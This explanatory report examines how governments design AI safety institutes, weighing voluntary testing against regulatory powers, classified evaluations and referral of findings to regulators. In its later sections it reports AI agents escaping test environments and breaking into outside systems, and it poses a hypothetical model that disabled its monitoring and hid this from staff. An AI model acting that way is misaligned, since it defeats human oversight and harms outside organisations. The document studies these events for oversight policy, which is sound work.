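# How to Design an AI Safety Institute: Regulators, Classified Information and Information-Sharing

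## What AI safety institutes are and the choices in designing one

An AI safety institute is a government technical body that evaluates advanced AI models and advises officials on their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and governments in Europe, Asia and North America have since set up others under various names. The institutes exist largely because the companies that build the most capable models understand them far better than ministries do. In June 2023 the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had one AI researcher. A year later the British institute (UK AISI) had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its first-year review.

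### What an evaluation involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how it behaves. Safety evaluations focus on capabilities that could cause serious harm and on whether the developer's safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the developer releases the model, while there is still time to fix a fault or delay the launch.

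In an early case in 2024, the AI company Anthropic gave UK AISI access to its language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it. UK AISI ran a safety evaluation, the American institute received the results, and Anthropic released the model in June. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the case, based on Anthropic's own announcements. The paper also lists what UK AISI tested in the evaluations it published that May: whether models could help with cyber-attacks, provide expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that might be used for harm, or carry out long sequences of actions on their own in ways that people would find hard to control, and whether users could bypass the models' safeguards with prompts.

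The version of a model that an institute receives affects what its tests can find. A model may refuse a dangerous request that it is able to fulfil, so an evaluator who sees only refusals learns about the model's safeguards but little about its capabilities. Developers therefore sometimes give the American institute versions with reduced safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*.

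Anthropic granted UK AISI voluntary access, which a developer gives by agreement and may refuse or withdraw. It could have released the model whatever UK AISI found. The arrangement looked fragile at first. Araujo and colleagues mention press reports from April 2024 that companies were failing to cooperate with UK AISI, which UK AISI denied. By 2026, SecureWorld reports, every major American developer of frontier models had agreed to pre-release testing, and the American institute had completed more than 40 assessments. These figures show that companies will open their models to a government that cannot force them to. They are weaker evidence that companies would do so when a bad result would prevent a launch.

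Evaluation also has limits that even full access would not remove. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in 2024 that developers can game benchmarks and adversarial tests, and that examining a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in the many settings where people will use it (summarised in Araujo et al.).

### Origins around the Bletchley summit

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. DSIT (2023) presented the institute to Parliament in a command paper, which states government policy but creates no legal powers. The countries at the summit signed a declaration that singled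 out the most capable general-purpose models and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. The institutes adopted this focus, which is much narrower than AI policy as a whole.

*The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, an insider's account, describes how Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, shortly after President Biden's executive order on AI. The institute's main purpose was to design and run the tests foreseen in voluntary commitments that the administration had already negotiated with AI developers. Voluntary access was therefore part of the American design from the beginning, rather than a stopgap until a law was passed.

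Japan founded its institute in February 2024. The European Union's AI Office, which opened in early 2024, instead came out of the AI Act, a law that European institutions had been preparing since 2021. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link these bodies in an international network. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* lists the network's initial members as the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. Technical experts from the members first met in San Francisco that November.

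### Three shared features and a change of names

Araujo and colleagues call the British, American and Japanese institutes the "first wave" and find three features in all of them.

All three are technical bodies inside government. Being part of government probably helped them negotiate access with companies, since a company that refuses a request may expect a law to follow. It may also have helped them get sensitive information from other agencies. The technical work attracted researchers who would not ordinarily join a ministry, including Paul Christiano in the United States, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, and Geoffrey Irving in Britain.

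They also share a mandate for the safety of advanced models, and leave the use of AI in hospitals, schools or banks to the departments already responsible for those sectors. None of them is a regulator, meaning a body with legal power to demand information, forbid conduct or impose penalties. Araujo and colleagues think this kept the institutes small and quick and spared them political fights.

The similarities between the three institutes are not independent evidence that the design works. The same British process influenced the design of all three, so their common features may reflect imitation as much as three governments separately reaching the same answer. The institutes were also not equally active. When Araujo and colleagues wrote in October 2024, only UK AISI had published substantial evaluation work, and the Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development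 of its own.

Since then, the word "safety" has been disappearing from the names of these bodies. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 President Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, and CAISI was renamed again to match. Its host, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes its duties under the new name in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The international network has also dropped the word, and NIST now calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

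FedScoop, a news site that covers the American government, judged in June 2025 that the American body's primary role was more or less the same after the name change. That still holds for testing, as CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads evaluations of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its wider mandate has changed more. In 2024 the institute's first stated goal was to advance the science of AI safety. NIST now also asks CAISI to assess the systems of foreign adversaries, track international competition, and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. The safety mandate has proved the easiest of the three features for a new administration to change.

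### The main institutes compared

The table shows where each body sits, its legal basis, and what it can require of developers. The last column gives the date of the information. The American entry is current, but those for South Korea, Singapore, Canada, France and India describe the institutes' first years, and later reorganisations may have changed these arrangements.

| Body | Host | Legal basis | Powers over developers | As of |
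|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | DSIT | Government decision | None; voluntary access | 2025 |
| US: CAISI | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Department's decision | None; voluntary agreements | Nov 2026 |
| EU: AI Office | European Commission | Commission decision of January 2024; AI Act | Monitors compliance and investigates infringements | 2025 |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | Government decision | None | 2024 |
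| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | State electronics research institute, under the science ministry | AI Basic Act | None of its own | 2025 |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | University centre, designated by the state media and technology authority | Designation of an existing body | None | 2024 |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Innovation ministry | Government programme | None | 2024 |
| France: national institute for AI evaluation and security | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Government decision | None | 2025 |
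| India: AI Safety Institute | Electronics and IT ministry, working through partner institutions | Government programme | None | 2025 |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Coalition of existing institutions | No separate statute known | None known | June 2025 |

China's CnAISDA is only partly comparable to other AI safety institutes. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that its main function was to represent China in international discussions, including those with other institutes, and that it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently.

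The EU AI Office differs from other AI safety institutes because its job is to enforce rules as well as evaluate models. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compared it with UK AISI when both were about a year old. UK AISI had evaluated 16 models but had no power to investigate anyone. The AI Office could investigate infringements of the AI Act, but it had carried out no technical evaluations and was still looking for a lead scientific adviser. The comparison supports only limited conclusions, because the AI Office had a large law to put into effect and its technical unit was not yet in place. Still, the AI Office's legal powers did not give it the capacity to test models, which UK AISI had built without such powers.

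Most of the bodies in the table were created by a government decision. A minister can create such an institute in weeks, and a later minister can rename, redirect or close it nearly as fast.

### The design questions

A government setting up an AI safety institute must decide how closely the institute will work with regulators, how much classified information it will hold, and with whom it will share what it learns. These questions came up early, at a small expert workshop that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, convened in 2024. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), the memo that followed in July, lists coordination with regulatory bodies and "classified material and information-sharing" among the workshop's takeaways, questions and tradeoffs. It also lists evaluations, standards, international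 coordination, possible regional institutes, and the institutes' part in an international scientific report on AI safety.

The workshop met under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Officials and company staff can therefore describe problems that they could not raise in public, which makes a memo of this kind a good guide to what informed people were worrying about, but poor evidence on whether they were right. Readers cannot tell how many participants held a view, whether the person who voiced it worked for a developer or a ministry, or who was absent. The date also matters, because in July 2024 no institute had yet changed its name and the EU AI Office had only just opened.

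In this report, a "structural tradeoff" exists when the same feature of an institute's design advances one aim and makes another harder to achieve. This is stricter than the everyday meaning of "tradeoff". A staff shortage does not count, because a larger budget would relieve it, whereas the difficulty in a structural tradeoff comes from the very feature that produces the benefit and would remain even with more money.

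An institute with the legal power to make a developer hand over a model no longer depends on goodwill, but the developer then has reason to treat each conversation as possible evidence against it. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) recommends that companies report early signs of dangerous capabilities to institutes, partly because institutes do not compete with them and in most countries do not regulate them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* similarly argues that UK AISI should become an independent body without regulatory functions. Both papers make predictions about how companies will behave, and the European experience is only beginning to test those predictions.

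Access to classified information involves a similar trade-off. Judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon may require classified knowledge, which a government has formally marked as secret and restricts to people with a security clearance and a need to know. An institute with this knowledge can ask more precise questions, but it must keep some of its answers from the public, foreign partners and sometimes the developer whose model it tested. The American government has divided the work, with CAISI leading unclassified evaluations and coordinating with the defence department and the intelligence agencies.

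Sharing a warning about a dangerous capability helps other governments prepare, but the warning often reaches more people than those who most need it, and any recipient could leak it. Thurnherr and colleagues therefore advise UK AISI and the EU AI Office to work together on standards and on testing models already in use, but to conduct pre-deployment evaluations of sensitive national security threats separately.

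One government's decision about its institute's legal powers can also limit what another government's institute is able to share. Araujo and colleagues ask how information about a model's capabilities will flow between two institutes when one does only research and the other is part of a regulator. A developer that confides in the research institute may not want the regulator to see what it disclosed.

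## Whether the evaluator should also be the regulator

How much a developer tells an institute may depend on what the institute can do with the information. A government can give a public body four powers over AI models, or divide them among several bodies. The power to test lets a body run evaluations on any model it has access to. The power to advise lets it pass results and recommendations to ministers, developers or the public, who are free to ignore them. The power to demand information lets it penalize a developer that refuses to hand over documents or give access to a model. The power to forbid lets it stop a release, order changes or take a model off the market.

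UK AISI and CAISI can only test and advise. The EU AI Office has all four powers, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce its demands. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the AI Act orders these powers by severity. Article 91 lets the Office require documents and other information from a developer. If these are not enough, or if the Act's scientific panel raises an alert about a serious risk, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and this can include access to source code. Article 93 lets the Office require the developer to reduce a risk and, in the extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses information or access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's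 *Article 101* page.

A legislature could also let an institute demand access to models while leaving all release decisions to another body. Such an institute would count as a regulator, but developers would have less to fear from it than from a body that can block a launch.

### The argument for separation

People who want evaluators to have no legal powers argue that evaluators need information only developers hold, and that developers will tell them less if they can punish developers.

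The least disputed point is that evaluators need information from developers. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine industries and found that auditors in all of them had difficulty getting information that the audited firm controls and checking the firm's claims. With AI, this is hardest before release, when only the developer has the model. Even access to the model may not be enough. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected in *Safety first?* (2024) that evaluators usually just send the model prompts through an interface, and that without seeing the training data they can hardly judge whether it has capabilities that nobody thought to test.

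Evaluators depend less on the developer after a model's release. UK AISI ran its April 2024 tests on publicly available models. The EU AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other companies' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A whistleblower might come forward before a launch, but most of this information arrives too late to affect the launch. The premise therefore holds for pre-deployment evaluation but is weaker for later work. It also complicates the case for separation, because a developer that alone holds the information can choose what to show. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which an institute tests one version of a model and the public gets another.

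There is less agreement that legal powers make developers more guarded. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from a European think tank, suggested that the EU AI Office would find it harder to build trust with companies while enforcing rules on them. It gave a less certain view of Britain, where binding rules might damage UK AISI's relationships with developers or might usefully stop developers from going back on their promises. Some of the best evidence that legal powers make developers more guarded comes from legal advice. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, an article for companies that receive the Office's formal requests, advises them to review and verify every reply thoroughly before sending it, since the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer.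 A researcher who notices something odd in a half-trained model is unlikely to mention it casually through that channel.

But developers also have reasons to cooperate that do not depend on the evaluator's power over them. CEPA, a policy research centre, reported in 2026 that UK AISI had found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before release. A developer cannot easily buy that kind of help. CEPA's account favours voluntary testing, and its author was a Google Public Policy Fellow, but British officials gave a similar explanation in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024). They said companies had come forward because the institute was "world leading". They also expected the legislation then promised to make it easier to work with more companies. If legal powers mainly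 deterred developers from cooperating, the officials should have expected that law to make their work harder.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the candour a regulator loses is worth more than the information it gains by compulsion. A developer can withdraw its consent, and a body with legal powers can compel disclosures that no developer would volunteer.

Other dangerous industries give some reason to doubt that claim. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed to medicines, where regulators decide what evidence a company must supply and whether it may sell the product, and concluded that testing AI models means little without similar powers. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies took a larger part in auditing where risks were severe and uncertain, checks were costly and the information was sensitive. In the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, public bodies judge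 the results and collect evidence alongside the operators' own staff. Regulators in these industries do obtain secrets from the firms they oversee. However, Stein and colleagues describe who does the auditing, not whether it works. Supporters of separation can also reply that nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators mostly know what to ask for, whereas an AI evaluator is often looking for dangers that reporting requirements don't cover.

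### A model of the decision to disclose

A simple numerical example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a developer has found a worrying capability in an unreleased model and is deciding whether to tell an institute. Telling the institute brings a benefit *b* = 2, such as expert help in fixing the problem. If the finding reaches an enforcer, the developer suffers a loss *F* = 10, such as a delayed launch or a fine. The numbers are illustrative and the units are arbitrary.

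Let *p* be the probability that a disclosed finding reaches the enforcer. Disclosure is worth *b* − *pF* = 2 − 10*p* to the developer on average, and silence is worth zero, so the developer discloses voluntarily only if *p* is below *b*/*F* = 0.2.

Now suppose the law makes disclosure compulsory and every disclosure goes to the enforcer. Disclosing is worth 2 − 10 = −8 to the developer. A developer that conceals the finding pays a penalty of 40 if the enforcer catches it, which happens with probability *q*, so concealment is worth −40*q*. The developer discloses only if 40*q* > 8, or *q* > 0.2. The two thresholds are equal only because of the numbers chosen.

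| | Voluntary disclosure | Compulsory disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Value of disclosing | 2 − 10*p* | −8 |
| Value of keeping silent | 0 | −40*q* |
| Developer discloses if | *p* is below 0.2 | *q* is above 0.2 |

A voluntary scheme depends on keeping *p* low. Taking away the institute's legal powers lowers *p*, but not to zero, because the institute may still pass its findings to officials who have such powers. If developers came to believe that *p* had risen from 0.1 to 0.3, the value of disclosure would fall from 1 to −1 and they would stop disclosing.

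A compulsory scheme depends on how well the enforcer can catch concealment, which requires inspectors, informants and its own tests. The size of the penalty matters too. If the penalty were 20 instead of 40, the enforcer would have to catch concealment more than 40% of the time to deter it. If the penalty were below 8, concealment would still be worthwhile even if the enforcer caught every case. A regulator with large fines could therefore learn more than a voluntary institute if it had skilled staff, but less if it had few technical staff.

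The model leaves out several things that could change the answer, including the possibility that the enforcer may discover the problem without the developer's help. If the chance of that is 0.3, a developer that stays silent loses 3 on average, and it is better off disclosing voluntarily as long as *p* is below 0.5. An effective enforcer elsewhere in government can therefore make developers more willing to disclose problems to a separate institute.

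The loss *F* is not fixed either, because a regulator can treat candid companies more gently. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised to trust companies more if they sign its code of practice for general-purpose models, and to send more information requests to those that do not. The Commission can also accept a developer's binding commitments to reduce a risk and then declare that no further action is needed.

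Disclosure is also usually partial. A developer can answer the question it is asked but omit what matters most, or it may not know what its model can do. The calculation also leaves out what happens after disclosure. An institute that learns a great deal but cannot persuade anyone to act may prevent less harm than a regulator that learns less. Finally, the calculation assumes that the developer alone decides what to disclose, although in 2026 the American government also had a say in which foreign institutes saw new models.

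### Voluntary access in the United States and Britain

In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums that gave the American institute access to new models before and after their release, as reported in Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements allow testing in classified environments.

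The agreements fit the argument for separation. Five competing companies opened their models, often with reduced safeguards, to CAISI, which cannot fine them. But evaluators from other agencies may take part in CAISI's tests, and they give feedback through a taskforce on national security. The US government can also act against a model by other means. In June 2026 it temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A developer that shows CAISI a model therefore cannot assume that officials with power over the company won't learn the results. Developers may also have signed partly because refusing was risky.

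Voluntary access had a slower start in Britain. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised around the Bletchley summit to let UK AISI test their latest models before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, citing recent reporting, wrote that three of the four major developers had failed to do so by May 2024. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a committee of MPs also found that UK AISI had been unable to access some models, and that the committee asked the next government to name the developers that had refused. At about the same time, UK AISI said it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies. These accounts are compatible, since UK AISI could have tested one model early and missed several others. The refusals show that UK AISI's lack of legal powers was not enough to win developers' cooperation.

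The institute's access then improved without any change in its powers. It had tested 16 models in its first year and more than 30 in total by the summer of 2026. CEPA listed OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that summer among the companies that shared models before deployment. Over the same period, the institute built a reputation for good tests. Some developers told the Centre for Future Generations that they chose to work with UK AISI because it did the best work, although the Centre called this evidence anecdotal. In the model's terms, UK AISI seems to have gained access by raising *b* while *p* stayed low.

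### Who got access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company decided not to release it publicly. Instead, it gave access to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations through Project Glasswing. UK AISI tested the model and published its assessment about a week after the announcement. EU bodies got much less access, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, though it had not been able to test the model. The Commission would not say whether the EU AI Office had access.

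Anthropic gave UK AISI, an institute without regulatory powers, access to a model that it apparently withheld from the AI Office, a regulator, in the same month. This seems to support separating the evaluator from the regulator, but the two bodies also differed in other ways that could explain the result.

UK AISI was better able to test the model than the AI Office. It had more than 100 technical staff and could pay above normal government rates. The AI Office had more than 125 staff across all roles, but it had struggled to fill senior posts and its hiring took months. Pisonero Hernández reported in June 2026 that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Decoder argued that this lack of technical capacity was a better explanation than overregulation, and noted that Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice.

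Another explanation is legal. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that Anthropic had no binding obligations over Mythos because it had not put the model on the EU market. The Commission's guidelines do count some internal uses of a model as placing it on the market, so this was open to dispute. Either way, the Office could not yet enforce its demands in April, so if its powers discouraged Anthropic, it was because the company expected them to take effect in August.

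EU access to Mythos also required approval from the American government, which at first opposed sharing the model with any foreign government, to keep an American lead, according to StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*, which relays a report by CNBC. Britain may have had an advantage in getting access because it belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States.

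OpenAI's conduct is the hardest fact to reconcile with the idea that developers avoid regulators. In May 2026 a Commission spokesman said that OpenAI was offering access to its models on its own initiative, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet covered access (tportal, *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima*). The EU obtained OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber that month. Both companies faced the same regulator and the same law, so something else must explain the difference.

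Anthropic proposed in late May to give Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which does not enforce the AI Act. Negotiations over the terms and the American restrictions delayed the handover until September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Anthropic's choice of ENISA over the AI Office gives only weak support to separating the evaluator from the regulator, because Mythos is above all a cybersecurity model and ENISA would have been a natural choice even if the AI Office had no powers.

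By then UK AISI had lost access too. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the institute. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, described this as a first for a major model. UK AISI wrote that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model. On 25 September Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that OpenAI might also hold back its next model. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them.

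The British government lobbied for a reversal and got one. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how long this would last, he said a country reliant on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

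The episode confirms that voluntary access can disappear within weeks, but a British law would not necessarily have prevented the loss. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex responded that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The Ada Lovelace Institute had proposed in 2024 that Britain make access a condition of doing business in its market of nearly 70 million people. Such a condition could work on a developer that was merely reluctant. A developer caught between a British demand and an American instruction would have to defy one government or leave the British market, and a model offered only to selected partners might never enter that market. The threat to access in September came from another government, and Britain cannot remove it by building trust with developers or by fining them.

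### The EU AI Office since August 2026

The EU AI Office has continued to seek voluntary cooperation since gaining enforcement powers. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the Office's first choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The Office has also been filling its technical gaps, and has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser.

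The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, external evaluation, and how they monitor the use of their models. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had taken no part in the informal dialogues, according to Mondaq. A body without regulatory powers could have done little except ask those companies again.

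The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic bear more directly on safety. Both companies had disclosed in the summer that their AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays a Euronews report, the two companies gave the Office documents voluntarily, and the Office sent formal requests after judging them insufficient. On this account, the companies did share information with a body that could punish them, but they shared less than it wanted, and its powers allowed it to formally request more.

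That step may discourage developers from reporting failures later. People who spoke to Bloomberg for Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said that in early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. If proceedings follow, other developers will have seen two companies report their own failures and come under investigation for them. The next such report should then be slower or less detailed if the argument for separation is right. Continued prompt reporting would be good evidence against it.

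The case has also exposed a limit on what the Office can compel. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, which is when pre-deployment evaluations take place. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Office would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Some lawyers dispute this reading. Until this is settled, the Office may need a developer's goodwill to see a model before release, much as UK AISI does.

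### The precedent of aviation reporting

American aviation has long had one agency that collects reports of mistakes and another that punishes them. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator, started a programme that offered pilots some protection from penalties if they reported unsafe incidents. The FAA soon concluded that the programme would work better if another body received the reports, and in 1976 it gave that task to the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since, with FAA funding.

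A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who has made or seen a mistake can send NASA a report. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, add reports to a public database and issue alerts about hazards. Under its own rules, the FAA, which regulates aviation, cannot use a report against the person who filed it unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, a pilot who reported it within ten days still avoids a fine or licence suspension, provided the violation was unintentional and the pilot has no other on record in the previous five years.

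NASA's role keeps *p* close to zero, and the protection from penalties adds to *b*. That protection matters only because the FAA might catch the pilot even without the report. The precedent therefore supports sending reports to a separate body while keeping the regulator.

Anonymity would be much harder in AI. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies that build frontier models, so readers could narrow the source of an unsigned report about an unreleased model's abilities to two or three companies. Developers may also have more to lose by reporting than pilots do, because they could be exposing a fault in a product that brings in much of their revenue, whereas a pilot admits to a mistake that is already over.

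NASA also does not need to examine the aircraft, whereas an AI evaluator needs the model itself. The FAA examines new aircraft, and a manufacturer cannot put an airliner into service without its approval. Stein and colleagues count aviation safety among the fields where public bodies are most heavily involved in auditing. NASA's confidential channel supplements this compulsory testing. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a channel through which developers' staff report incidents such as the agents' escapes of 2026, and a government could open one whether or not its evaluators have legal powers.

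## How an institute's findings reach regulators

An institute without legal powers can reduce a danger only if someone else acts on its findings. Usually that is the developer, which can fix a fault before release. But if the developer refuses, or the finding concerns the developer's own conduct, the finding is useful only if it reaches a body that can compel the developer to act.

### The channels

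Information can pass from an institute to a regulator in six ways.

| Channel | How it works | Can it carry a confidential finding about one developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Published guidance and standards | The institute publishes test methods or recommended practices, and regulators or lawmakers may adopt them | No |
| Informal advice | Institute staff answer questions from officials | Only as far as the developer's agreement allows |
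| Seconded staff | An institute employee works at the regulator for a time, or the reverse | Expertise moves freely, but confidences do not |
| Memorandum of understanding | Two bodies write down who will contact whom, about what and how quickly | Only if the law and the developer's agreement already permit it |
| Legal gateway | A statute permits a body to pass certain information to certain recipients despite a duty of confidence | Yes, if the body chooses |
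| Statutory duty to refer | A statute requires a body to pass certain information on | Yes, and it must |

A memorandum of understanding between two agencies can name contacts and set deadlines, but it cannot release either agency from a promise of confidentiality it made to a company. Only the company's consent or the law can do that. British financial regulators, for instance, commit an offence if they disclose a firm's confidential information except as the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 and its regulations allow.

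Gateways also limit who may receive information. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, has a clause on "sharing and use of information", according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that ministers later moved to restrict sharing abroad to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance.

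Workplace safety law offers a good example of a duty to refer. From January 2027, California's workplace regulator, Cal/OSHA, must immediately notify its own investigators and a prosecutor of serious accidents, whether it hears of them from the employer, the fire brigade or anyone else. National Law Review's *Understanding California AB 2321, Part 1* notes that the law also covers "serious exposures" without defining them, and advises employers to prepare for inquiries from several enforcement offices and to involve lawyers promptly.

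### Standards as a route into regulation

Standards can spread widely because they contain no company secrets. An institute works out how to measure something, such as how easily users can bypass a model's safeguards, and publishes the method. A standards body or government agency turns the method into a standard. A legislature or regulator then refers to that standard in a rule, which gives the method legal force without giving the institute any new powers.

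Texas's AI law already refers to guidance from NIST, which hosts CAISI. The law, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review if the company substantially follows NIST's risk management framework for generative AI or a comparable one. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires large developers to explain how they build national and international standards into their safety frameworks.

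NIST has also long run tests that others can use, although it has no regulatory power. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) offers NIST's face-recognition programme as a model for AI evaluation. Developers submit their algorithms voluntarily, and NIST ranks them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. Buyers can use the rankings to compare products, and a regulator could consult them too.

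But standards are slow, and they describe good practice in general, so a regulator can't learn from them that a particular company's unreleased model is dangerous. It could learn this from a published evaluation, though that may come too late. Brookings recounts that OpenAI released the full version of its o1 model on 5 December 2024, and the American institute published its pre-deployment evaluation on 18 December. A regulator relying on the published report would have learned the results 13 days after the model's release.

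Guidance can also bring an institute closer to being a regulator if companies must follow it. In August 2026 Lord Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment to the British cyber bill that would have required digital service providers relying on AI to follow guidance from UK AISI as well as from the data protection regulator (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). UK AISI would still have had no power to fine anyone.

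### Three rules for referral

A government has to decide when, if ever, an institute should pass specific findings to a regulator. A firewall keeps everything a developer discloses for testing from the regulator. Discretion lets the institute decide case by case whether to refer a finding. A duty requires it to refer any finding above a stated level of seriousness.

Suppose a law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as SB 53 generally does. An institute is testing a new model under a voluntary agreement that lets it use the developer's information only for the evaluation. A tester sees in the logs that six weeks earlier a previous version switched off its monitoring software and concealed this from staff. An engineer at the company mentions that nobody outside has heard about it. The developer has probably broken the law, but the institute cannot be certain, because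 the incident may fall below the legal threshold and the engineer may not know what the company's lawyers have filed.

A firewall does the most to encourage candour from the engineer, and the institute can help repair the monitoring. The institute can also urge the company to report the incident, but if the company refuses, the regulator does not find out and cannot warn other developers whose models may do the same. By keeping its promise to the developer, the institute avoids a claim for breach of confidence. But if the model later hurts someone, the institute will have to explain why a government body knew of a probable offence and did not report it. A court order or a statute also overrides a contractual firewall. A firewall therefore needs at least an exception for imminent danger, much as the American aviation reporting scheme does not protect reports about accidents or crimes.

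An institute with discretion can weigh the strength of the evidence and the danger against the damage a referral would do to its access. It could give the company a few days to report the incident itself and refer the matter only if the company did not. But an institute that depends on voluntary access always has a reason not to refer incidents, especially those involving the developers whose models matter most. Discretion is also the most legally awkward of the three options. The developer may complain that the institute broke its agreement, while victims may complain that it could have acted and did not. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority, so CAISI staff would need a firm legal basis for any referral that contained them. English courts recognise a public-interest defence to breach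 of confidence, but an official who relies on it learns whether a judge agrees only after making the disclosure.

If the institute has a duty to refer incidents, the regulator learns of them and can investigate. A statute that requires disclosure also overrides the institute's agreement with the developer, which protects the institute if the developer complains. The remaining legal risk is that the institute misjudges the threshold for referral and fails to refer something it should have. Officials who fear that mistake will tend to refer too much, and developers will prepare for testing as they would for an inspection, with lawyers deciding which logs the testers see.

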